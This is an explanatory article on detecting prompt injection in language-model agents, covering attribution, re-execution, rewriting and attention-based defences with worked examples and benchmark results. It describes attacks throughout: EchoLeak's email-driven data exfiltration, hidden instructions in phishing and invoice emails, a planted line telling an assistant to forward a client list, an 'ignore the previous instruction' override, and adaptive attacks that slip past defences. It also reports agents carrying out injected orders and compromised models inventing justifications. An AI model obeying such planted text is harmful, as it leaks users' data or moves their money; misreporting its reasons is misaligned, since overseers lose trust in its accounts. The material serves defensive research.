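# Using model explanations to detect prompt injection

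## What is a prompt injection, and what counts as an explanation of a model's response?

A prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that gets the model to follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or developer's. The term dates from 2022, when developers had begun to build applications that combined their own instructions with other people's text in a single prompt. OWASP, which publishes rankings of software risks, lists prompt injection first for such applications. One way to detect these attacks is to explain the model's response, by identifying which part of the input caused it and what happened inside the model to produce it, rather than rely on the text's wording alone.

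An assistant built on a language model usually receives text from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt of standing instructions, the user types a request, and the application adds outside content, such as an email, a web page or a search result. A person can see that these sources differ in authority, but the model receives all the text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes every token through the same layers. Markers in the sequence show where the user's words begin and where outside content ends, and developers train models to give some sources priority. But nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, and models sometimes fail to respect the priorities they learned.

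Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and no step in that process separates data from instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this. Marking outside text as data makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

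### Whose instruction is it?

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application, for example to make a customer-service bot drop its developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the application and plants the text in content the model will read later. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview. Most detection work concerns indirect injection, where the user is a victim and may never see the text. Untrusted text is any part of the input that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

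People often confuse injections with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is identified by whether the request is harmful, but Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) argue in *Get my drift?* that what matters for an injection is where the request came from. If a web page contains a line asking for a poem, and a model that should be summarising the page writes the poem, the injection has worked even though the poem is harmless.

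Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count text as an injection when it asks the model to do something other than what the user requested. A note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is therefore not an injection, though it reads like an instruction, and ordinary documents contain many such notes. Because this definition depends on the user's request, a filter that checks only the document will sometimes lack the necessary information.

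### An attack on a deployed product

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security privately showed Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Outlook, Teams and Office, leak a company's internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot gathers relevant material, including the attacker's email, and follows the instructions in it. Its answer contains a reference to an outside address, with confidential details written into the address. The employee's software loads that address automatically when it displays the answer, which sends the data out without a click. Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injections, but it missed this one. The email also included an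 instruction not to mention it, so the answer gave the employee no hint of where the instructions had come from.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Although EchoLeak was thus a demonstration, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world zero-click exploit of its type in a production system. The "zero-click" qualifier is necessary because, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the broader pattern, in which injected text makes a model put private data into a link, had already appeared in a dozen products.

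The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a similar, more recent flaw, since fixed, in which the attacker's text was in a calendar invitation. Criminals have also adopted the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but does not say how large the campaign was. Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action to change a vendor's payment details.

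In a simpler example than the invoice, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The email is about delivery dates and a price change, but halfway down is an instruction for the assistant to forward the client list to an outside address. The assistant is an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. Its tools let it read the mailbox, open files and send messages. The text a tool returns is called tool output, and here it contains the injection.

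### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations, or hidden states. For example, the word "forward" in the supplier's email has one set of activations at layer 10 and another at layer 20.

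Information moves between tokens through attention heads, and each layer has many of them. For every token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head draws information from the tokens in those proportions. When the model has read everything and is about to start its reply, one head might place 0.5 of its weight on the user's request and 0.1 on the injected line. With a different email, those two weights could be reversed.

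After the final layer, the model converts the activations of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. The application picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A tool call, such as one to send an email, is also a string of tokens generated this way. Suppose the reply has a 0.1% chance of opening with such a call when the supplier's email lacks the injected line, and a 60% chance when the email includes it. The line has then made the call likely before the model has produced a single token. Any information from the input that affects the first token of the reply must pass through the last token's position, which is why Abdelnabi and colleagues, and Kale and Vishwanath, both take their readings there.

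### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the function that does the conversion. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from inputs with and without injections. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until the scores separate the two groups.

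Suppose a probe scores four emails containing injections at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless emails at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An operator must choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. At 0.5, the system flags three of the four attacks and one of the five harmless emails, a false alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the system then catches only two attacks.

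AUROC measures how well the probe performs without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Four attacks and five harmless emails make 20 pairs. The attack scores higher in 17 of them (the attack at 0.6 scores below one harmless email, and the attack at 0.3 scores below two), so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

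A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable, because real attacks are rare. If 100 emails in 10,000 contain an injection, the probe above, with its threshold at 0.5, would catch 75 of them and raise 1,980 false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath count false alarms as a direct drawback, since each alarm sends the case to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation.

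A common benchmark for testing any of this on agents under attack is AgentDojo, released in 2024. According to Kale and Vishwanath, it simulates a bank, a travel booking service, Slack, and an office workspace where the agent handles email, a calendar and files. Every one of these four applications comes with a set of tools, a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker tasks, such as transferring money to the attacker. A test run pairs a user task with an attacker task and uses one of six templates to hide the attacker's task in data the agent will read. The simpler templates put a single phrase such as "TODO:" before the attacker's task, while others use a formatted block that addresses the agent and carries the user's signature. A clean run has the same user task and no injection. The supplier's email would fit in the office workspace.

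Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models. With the formatted block, the attack success rate (the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task) was 9 to 30%, depending on the model. Most of the attacked runs in that collection are therefore failed attacks, so a detector can do well on the attacked runs even if it is bad at spotting successful attacks. AgentDojo's injections also arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer, which may not be true of injections in real mail.

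### Five kinds of explanation

A filter that scans the supplier's email for suspicious phrases classifies the email but doesn't explain what the assistant did with it. The methods below are all meant to explain this, but they require very different things from the operator.

| Explanation | What an operator could learn about the supplier's email | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output attribution | Whether the assistant still tries to send the client list after someone deletes the line | Running the model again on altered input; some versions need its internals |
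| Attention | How much weight the heads put on the injected line and on the user's request | Attention weights |
| Probes on activations | Whether the activations resemble those from earlier inputs with injections | Activations, plus labelled examples for training |
| Readouts of internal concepts | Which concepts, "fraud" for instance, are active as the model reads the line | Activations, plus a tool that translates them |
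| Written reasoning | What the model writes about the line before it acts | The reasoning text, if the provider supplies it |

The three middle rows require white-box access, the ability to read a model's activations and attention. Customers who use a closed model through an API do not have it. Gupta and Tembey consider it realistic for an operator who runs an open-weight model. The makers of closed models have it for their own products, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its services. An operator can use a signal to block a reply only if the signal is available before the reply starts. Signals that depend on the reply's own tokens can only support monitoring or a later intervention.

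It is debatable whether all five count as explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, arranges these methods on a scale from correlation to cause. Attribution identifies which inputs matter for an output but not how the model used them, and different attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same output. Probes generally provide no causal evidence, because a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activations, and the model may not use it. Researchers have long disputed how much attention weights explain. Some of the concepts that readout tools extract may also play no part in producing the output. A correlate of an attack can still be good enough for detection, provided the correlation holds when the attacks change.

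### Exposure, recognition and compromise

An alarm about the supplier's email could indicate exposure, recognition or compromise. Exposure means that the model has just read text containing an injection, whether or not it obeys. Recognition means that the model represents the text as suspicious or as an attack. Compromise means that the attack has worked and the injection has shaped the model's response or action.

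If the assistant summarises the delivery dates and ignores the injected line, it has been exposed to the attack but may not have recognised it. If the summary warns the user that the email contains a suspicious request for the client list, the assistant has also recognised the attack. If the assistant sends the list, it has been compromised. It may or may not have recognised the attack, since a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out.

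An injection can compromise a model without triggering a tool call, as in Barracuda's invoice example, where the damage is a false item in a summary. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only if the response visibly does what the attacker wanted, so a response that only quotes, translates or warns about the injection does not count.

A signal may track one of these events and miss the others. A probe trained on emails with and without injections hasn't been trained on whether the agent obeyed, so it may score an attack the agent ignored just as high as one it followed. That would suit a mail administrator who wants to quarantine hostile messages. Someone trying to protect the client list needs a signal that the agent has been compromised before the call to send the email goes through.

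## Can comparing inputs with outputs show that outside text caused an action?

The simplest check compares what an agent is about to do with what its user asked for. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a guardrail that developers can add to their agents, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. The agent proposes two tool calls, one to fetch the weather and another to wire money to an unknown recipient. Before either call runs, a second language model reads the recent conversation and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the agent has departed from the user's goal. A money transfer has nothing to do with the weather, so the guardrail stops the agent. It runs a similar check on the tools' results, so a weather report that included the user's bank balance would also be flagged. The guardrail should allow clumsy or incomplete attempts at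 the user's task.

OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,046 AgentDojo runs, 97 of them harmless, and 537 synthetic attacks. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the AUROC was 0.9865, but the guardrail caught no attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. These results differ so much because there were few harmless runs. One false alarm in 97 is more than 1%, so the threshold has to be above every harmless score, and a single harmless run with a top score is enough to reduce detection to zero. GPT-5 caught 58% at the same false alarm rate. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported that the default model caught 98.6% at that rate, but on 1,000 synthetic conversations, which were presumably easier to classify.

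Even a perfect matcher wouldn't identify the cause of an action. An agent can make an unrelated call without an attack, because it misread the request or invented a step. An attack can also produce a call that fits the request. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email the supplier an updated order, and an injected line gives a different address. The assistant still sends an email, as the user asked. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a data-flow attack, because the attacker only changes what goes into the call and needs no tool beyond those the task already requires. The paper also warns against simply asking the agent why it acted, since a compromised model can make up a justification. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning face a related difficulty.

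### Removing one part of the input at a time

Finding a cause requires changing the input and checking whether the action changes with it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this with leave-one-out attribution. A language model can assign a probability to any string of tokens, including a tool call that an agent has already proposed. CausalArmor, their guardrail, takes the logarithm of the proposed call's probability with the whole input in place, removes one part of the input, and takes it again. The bigger the drop, the more that part supported the call:

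score(X) = [log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)] / |Y|

Here Y is the proposed action, X is the part of the input, and |Y| is the action's length in tokens. Without the division, long actions would tend to get bigger scores just for being long.

CausalArmor computes one score for the user's request and one for each untrusted part, where a part is the result of a single tool call. It flags an untrusted part when

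score(part) > score(request) − τ

The operator chooses the margin τ. At zero, the rule flags a part only if it supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ flags more parts, and a large enough value flags all of them. The check runs only when the agent proposes something with consequences, such as sending a message or writing a file, not when it reads or searches.

The assistant has read the supplier's email and now proposes to send the client list to an outside address. In this invented example, the call is 10 tokens long and has a log-probability of −2 (about 14%) with everything present. Without the user's request for a summary, the log-probability is −2.1 (about 12%), and without the email it is −9 (about 0.01%). Dividing each drop by the call's length gives the request a score of (−2 + 2.1)/10 = 0.01 and the email a score of (−2 + 9)/10 = 0.7. CausalArmor flags the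 email because its score is higher. The request barely changed the call's probability, whereas the email made the call about 1,100 times more likely.

In a harmless example, also with invented numbers, the supplier's email contains no injection. The user asks the assistant to read it and write to a colleague, whose address is in the request, to say whether the delivery is on schedule. The log-probability of the resulting 10-token call is −3 with everything present, −11 without the request and −4 without the email. The request scores 0.8 and the email 0.1, so the call passes with τ at zero. It would also pass with τ at 0.5, where the threshold for the email is 0.3. With τ at 0.75, the threshold falls to 0.05 and CausalArmor would flag the harmless email.

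A low score for the request triggers the rule only if something else scores higher. Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can lose track of its task because it isn't capable enough, which lowers the request's score even though no outside passage has redirected it.

Providers of closed models often don't let customers obtain these log-probabilities, and repeated queries to a large model would be expensive anyway. Attention weights would take less computation, but they require white-box access. CausalArmor therefore computes its scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, which processes the full input and all the reduced versions in one batch. The scores explain why the call is likely for Gemma, which may not be why the agent chose it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from models that differed tenfold in size correlated at 0.94. They also tried stand-in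 models from three families with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, and found that those above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. These results are good evidence that the substitution works for detection, but weaker evidence that the two models would give the same explanation for any particular call.

### What CausalArmor does with a flagged passage

When CausalArmor flags a passage, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, removes the instructions from it and keeps the facts, using the user's request and the proposed tool as context. The agent isn't stopped, and it then chooses its action again.

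Sometimes cleaning the passage isn't enough. In one AgentDojo run, a user told a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The attacker had added a claim that the file was only a preview and that the agent had to make a transfer to see the rest. The cleaning model removed this claim, but the agent's reasoning still treated the transfer as a requirement, and the agent sent the money. CausalArmor therefore replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after the flagged passage with a placeholder. With the placeholder, the agent went back to the rent increase, the notice's real subject. Averaged over all agents and attacks, the attack success rate was 1.75% without this step and 0.29% with it.

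Kim and colleagues tested three agents on AgentDojo. The attack success rates below are for the benchmark's usual template, a message written as if it came from the user. Times are relative to the same agent without a defence.

| Agent | Attack success rate, before and after | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Time on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.30 times |
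| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3%, 0.0% | 89.4%, 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.22 times |

Newer models may have seen the usual template in training, so Kim and colleagues added two of their own, the fake preview notice and a fake database error. With CausalArmor, attacks using either template succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. The two stronger agents completed fewer harmless tasks with the defence, a drop of 6 to 7 percentage points.

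It is less clear how much of the protection comes from attribution. PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to strip instructions from all outside text, did about as well in the same tests, with attack success rates of 0.6%, 0.0% and 0.1% on the usual template. But harmless tasks took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long with it, and the agents completed fewer of them. Attribution seems to help here mainly by showing the operator when cleaning is unnecessary.

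DoomArena is a harder test. Its agent serves customers of a simulated online shop, and the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation as it happens and rewrites the product catalogue in response. It can also delete information that the agent needs. On 115 tasks, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 88.9% of cases without a defence and in 3.7% with CausalArmor. CausalArmor lowered completion of harmless tasks from 73.6% to 71.0%. PIGuard, a classifier that reads only the text, reduced attack success to 5.6%, but it lowered completion of harmless tasks to 55.1%. The attacker doesn't adapt to CausalArmor's scores, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone trying to keep those scores low.

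Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that a run includes any malicious action:

chance ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text still favours that action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ equal to 8 (invented values again), the limit is 1.7%. The formula assumes that the cleaning has worked, which a clever attacker would try to prevent. Kim and colleagues call the guarantee conditional and say nobody should rely on CausalArmor alone.

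### Running the agent again without the request

A re-execution test makes the agent choose again under changed conditions, whereas leave-one-out attribution rescores an action the agent has already proposed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends very little on what its user asked for. The defence, also called MELON, runs the agent a second time on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the contents and carry out any instructions found there. MELON raises an alarm if the second run produces a tool call that closely resembles one in the original run, because the outside text was then enough to produce the call without the user's request.

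With the supplier's email, the second run would summarise the delivery dates and send the client list to the outside address. If the original run also proposes to send the list there, the calls match and MELON stops the agent before it sends the list. If the original run has ignored the injected line, the calls don't match and the agent continues, because MELON tries to detect whether the agent is following an injected instruction, not whether it has read one.

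The method depends on several details. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's request, the agent tended to imitate the earlier tool calls in its history, so they replaced the request with the neutral prompt. The two runs may also reach the attacker's task at different times, since the original run often finishes some of the user's work first. MELON therefore keeps every call from the masked run and compares each new call in the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treats a similarity above 0.8 as a match. For emails it compares only the recipients, because two runs will word the same malicious message differently. The choice of what to compare had the largest effect. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's whole output instead of just the tool calls, the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

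On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, a larger loss than CausalArmor's, in part because MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm. MELON also roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but the two runs can happen in parallel, so the user doesn't wait twice as long.

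Zhu and colleagues call the defence provable because they show that the error rate of one version, which takes a vote across many different neutral prompts, falls exponentially with the number of prompts. The bound holds only if the reruns make their mistakes independently, and reruns of one model on one email very likely don't.

### Weakening the command and keeping the facts

AttriGuard, a defence built by He and colleagues, instead leaves the user's request in place and weakens the orders in the outside text by rewording them as reports. The agent should still choose an action that the user's request calls for, but should drop one that it chose only because the outside text demanded it.

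At each step, the agent proposes its tool calls as usual. An auxiliary model, GPT-4.1 mini in the main tests, then rewrites the tool outputs. The first rewrite turns structured data, such as lists of fields and values, into plain sentences, because agents tend to execute anything that looks like a function call. The second changes direct address into the third person, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." An optional third rewrite weakens justifications, so a claim that a payment is required becomes a statement that the text describes the payment as relevant. Most tests used the first two rewrites.

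The agent then repeats the step with the rewritten material. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions the same as in the original run, because two independent runs would diverge for reasons unrelated to an attack. It allows a proposed call if the second attempt includes a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the proposed call is still consistent with the user's task. If a call fails these checks, AttriGuard blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent can continue.

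For the supplier's email, the replayed agent would read "the email states that the client list should be forwarded" to a certain address. Since the agent was asked only for a summary, it would probably mention this and send nothing. The original call to send the list would then fail the test.

A simpler design would skip the comparison and have the agent always work from the weakened text. He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 mini. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 61.8% of harmless tasks, against 70.6% with AttriGuard, because the rewriting damages details that the agent needs. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check, so the agent can still act on the original. The amount of weakening also matters, as 12.2% of attacks succeeded with only the first rewrite.

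He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four agents on AgentDojo against four static attacks, whose wording is fixed in advance, and none of the attacks succeeded. They report a utility loss of about 3%, but the loss varied a good deal. Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer of the travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, each of which has to pass its own test. AttriGuard uses about twice the tokens of an undefended agent and takes about three times as long. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, also stopped every attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.4% for AttriGuard.

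### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops every attack with fixed wording may still fail against an attacker who adapts, so He and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. They told an automated attacker how each defence worked, which calls it had blocked and why. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases and could revise its text between attempts. AttriGuard used all three rewrites in this test. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% against PromptArmor, 52.5% against PIGuard and 82.0% against MELON. With 500 attempts, MELON's figure rose to 90.2% and AttriGuard's didn't change. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker succeeded in 9.8% of cases against AttriGuard and in 24.6% to 55.7% against the other defences tested.

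MELON had stopped all of these cases when the wording was fixed. An attacker who knows its design can try to make the injected instruction depend on the user's request, so that the agent has nothing to follow in the masked run. He and colleagues don't report how often their attacker did this.

AttriGuard's 6.6% is four successful attacks out of 61, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 16%, and the figure comes from the defence's own designers. All four attacks had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker had removed the commanding language and left a hint that more detailed information was available there. An agent looking for information might well follow such a hint, and rewriting it as a report changes nothing because it was never an order. AttriGuard may be considerably weaker when the attacker's goal looks like a sensible step in the user's task.

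### Shared influence and attacks on the answer

Leave-one-out attribution has a weakness that the re-execution tests avoid. Suppose the injected line appears in two emails, which the assistant opens with separate tool calls. Removing either email leaves the other in place, so the action stays almost as likely. In the invented example, the action's log-probability might fall from −2 to only −2.05 when one email is removed, and to −9 when both are. Each email then scores 0.005, less than the request's 0.01, so CausalArmor flags neither with τ at zero. A small positive margin would catch this case, but the rule would still be comparing two numbers close to zero.

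Kim and colleagues discuss a related attack that splits one instruction across several passages. They think it is hard to carry out in natural language, because some passage usually has to turn the preparation into an immediate demand, and that passage will get a high score. AgentDojo attacks that unfolded over several steps showed this pattern. Kim and colleagues accept that an ideal attacker could spread the influence too thinly for any one passage to stand out, and suggest scoring groups of passages together. MELON and AttriGuard don't need to find the responsible passage, because MELON keeps all the outside text and AttriGuard weakens all of it.

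None of the three defences covers attacks that work entirely through the agent's answer. CausalArmor checks consequential tool calls, MELON compares tool calls, and such attacks are outside AttriGuard's stated aims. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 achieved their goal in text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Barracuda's invoice email, which plants a false item in a summary, would get past all three defences in the same way. EchoLeak might too, since the confidential data left through an address in Copilot's answer.

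One could compute leave-one-out scores for sentences in an answer, but the comparison with the user's request would no longer be meaningful, because a summary of an email is supposed to depend on the email. Removing the email would make every sentence of a faithful summary unlikely, just as it would a planted sentence.

### When the user wants outside text to decide

The same problem affects tool calls when the user hands a decision over to a document. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9.3% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that in every case the user had told the agent to follow instructions from another source. One user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The bill includes instructions to send the money to a certain account, and the masked run follows them, so its tool call matches the one in the original run. Another user asks the agent to do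 everything on a to-do list on a web page.

Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks and that MELON is right to flag them, since anyone who can edit the list controls the agent. That is true, but the user did ask for the bill to be paid, and an assistant that refuses is not much use for that task. He and colleagues instead exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine an action or one of its critical details. They removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 combinations of user task and attack. The 62 also include the attacks on text alone. AttriGuard's 0% applies only to the remaining cases. The exclusion is narrow. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol still counts as an attack.

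Attribution can't show whether the bill is genuine, even in principle, because the payment depends on the file to the same degree and for the same reason whether the account number is the car rental company's or an attacker's. An operator has to find that out another way, for example by checking the account against earlier payments.

More ordinary tasks raise a milder version of this problem. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool. If a leave-one-out test removes the tool's result, the model has to guess the number, and the probability of the call falls sharply. The tool's result therefore gets a high score, though the user chose Alice as the recipient and the tool only supplied her account number.

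To measure the effect, Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 pairs of cases. In both versions of each pair, the user authorises the same action and the agent takes it with the same arguments. The only difference is whether a necessary value comes from the user or from a legitimate tool. They scored the actions by CausalArmor's published formula, with Gemma 3 12B and then with Llama 3.3 70B. With both models, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool. They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised actions looked more like attacks overall, so the score contains information about attacks. On average, however, moving a value from the user to a tool changed the score more than making the action unauthorised did. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

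Ahad and colleagues found the same tendency in AgentDojo-style tasks that they hadn't built to test for it. Among 29 consequential decisions in harmless runs, the user's request outweighed the outside text 75.0% of the time when the user had supplied the needed value, and 16.7% of the time when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small. CausalArmor's code also wasn't available, so they rebuilt the method from its description and checked that it gave broadly similar results. A false flag does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks actions. If the cleaning model works correctly, it leaves Alice's account number in place and the agent only loses some time.

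AttriGuard should handle Alice's transfer better, since its rewriting is meant to preserve facts. But in tests by Ahad and colleagues, it did not separate authorised from unauthorised actions. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of the matching unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it received, but 57.5% of unauthorised calls passed the replay automatically and never reached the judge, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. Ahad and colleagues had constructed these cases and fixed the actions in advance. When they let agents run freely on 14 ordinary tasks, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. After a call was blocked, some agents went on to complete the authorised action and others never did.

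## Does the model's attention move to the injected text?

CausalArmor, MELON and AttriGuard all need extra model runs to find out what led to an action. Attention weights are already computed in the agent's normal run, and Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) reported in *Attention Tracker* that these weights change in a recognisable way during an attack. When Llama 3 8B read harmless data, certain attention heads put much of their weight from the last input token on the original instruction. When the data contained an injection, the same heads shifted weight from the original instruction to the injected one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect and built a detector on it, also called Attention Tracker. The detector did much worse when other groups later tested it on harder attacks and on agents.

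### From attention weights to an alarm

Most heads don't show the effect, so the first step is to find those that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and gave each one to the model as data, with an instruction to say a certain word. They then did the same with a basic attack at the end of each sentence, an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For every head, they added up the weight that the last token put on the instruction, and compared the normal and attacked inputs. They kept a head if

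(normal mean − k × normal SD) − (attack mean + k × attack SD) > 0

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the head's reading varies from one sentence to the next, and k is 4. A head's attention to the instruction therefore has to drop by much more than it usually varies. The heads below are invented.

| Head | Normal mean (SD) | Attack mean (SD) | Result of the rule | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
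| A | 0.60 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.03) | 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.04) | 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 (0.06) | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.26 − 0.50 = −0.24 | No |

Head C also pays less attention to the instruction under attack, but its readings vary too much for the rule to keep it.

The second step runs on each new input. The focus score is the weight on the instruction, averaged over the heads that the rule kept, and the detector raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. Suppose that for the supplier's email without the injected line, head A puts 0.58 of its weight on the user's request and head B puts 0.66. The focus score is 0.62. With the injected line, the weights fall to 0.24 and 0.30, and the score to 0.27. A threshold of 0.45 would flag only the second email. But if a harmless email asking the reader to confirm a delivery date produced weights of 0.40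 and 0.46, its score would be 0.43 and the detector would flag it too. (These numbers are also invented.)

In Llama 3 8B, the rule keeps about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). On one test set, those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all the heads together. Raising k to 5 left about one head, and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

### The original tests

Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection combines ordinary language tasks. For example, a model might be instructed to correct a text's grammar, but the text contains an injected instruction to classify spam instead. Deepset contains short prompts, some harmless and some malicious. Attention Tracker's AUROC was at least 0.99 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.97 on deepset. It beat the best existing detector by up to 3.1 points on Open-Prompt-Injection and up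 to 10 points on deepset. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, did nearly as well on Open-Prompt-Injection (0.97) but scored only 0.75 on deepset.

The deepset prompts have no user instruction for the model to attend to, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" in front of each one. They also tried other openings with the smallest model. "Today is tuesday", which isn't an instruction, gave an AUROC of 0.965, higher than the 0.919 for "Tell me a joke". The focus score may depend largely on how strongly the data attracts attention, whether or not the data conflicts with what the user wanted. If so, a harmless instruction in the data, such as a colleague's note about bringing a laptop to a meeting, could also lower the score.

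Hung and colleagues also compared five ways of wording an attack. The simplest inserts the injected instruction with no preamble. The most elaborate combines special characters, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a fake answer to the original task. The more often a wording succeeded, the less total attention the model gave to the original instruction. This is some evidence that the shift is connected with obeying an injection as well as reading one. However, the comparison uses averages for only five wordings, which also differ in other ways. Gupta and Tembey later scored individual attacks and found a larger shift on average in the successful ones than in the failed ones.

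### Google DeepMind's re-test

The original tests used attacks with fixed templates and a single exchange. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the detector on automated attacks over several turns. Running it on Gemini would have cost too much, so they used Gemma 2 9B, one of the five models in the original tests.

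In the scenario, an attacker puts text in an email to make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to an outside address. Automated searches generated the attack text. In one search method, Actor Critic, a model repeatedly revises the text, guided by a score. The score is higher when the target model is more likely to make the malicious call and less likely to refuse. Without a defence, the best attacks succeeded 76% of the time with Actor Critic and 96% with a second method, Beam Search. The harmless cases were authentic emails.

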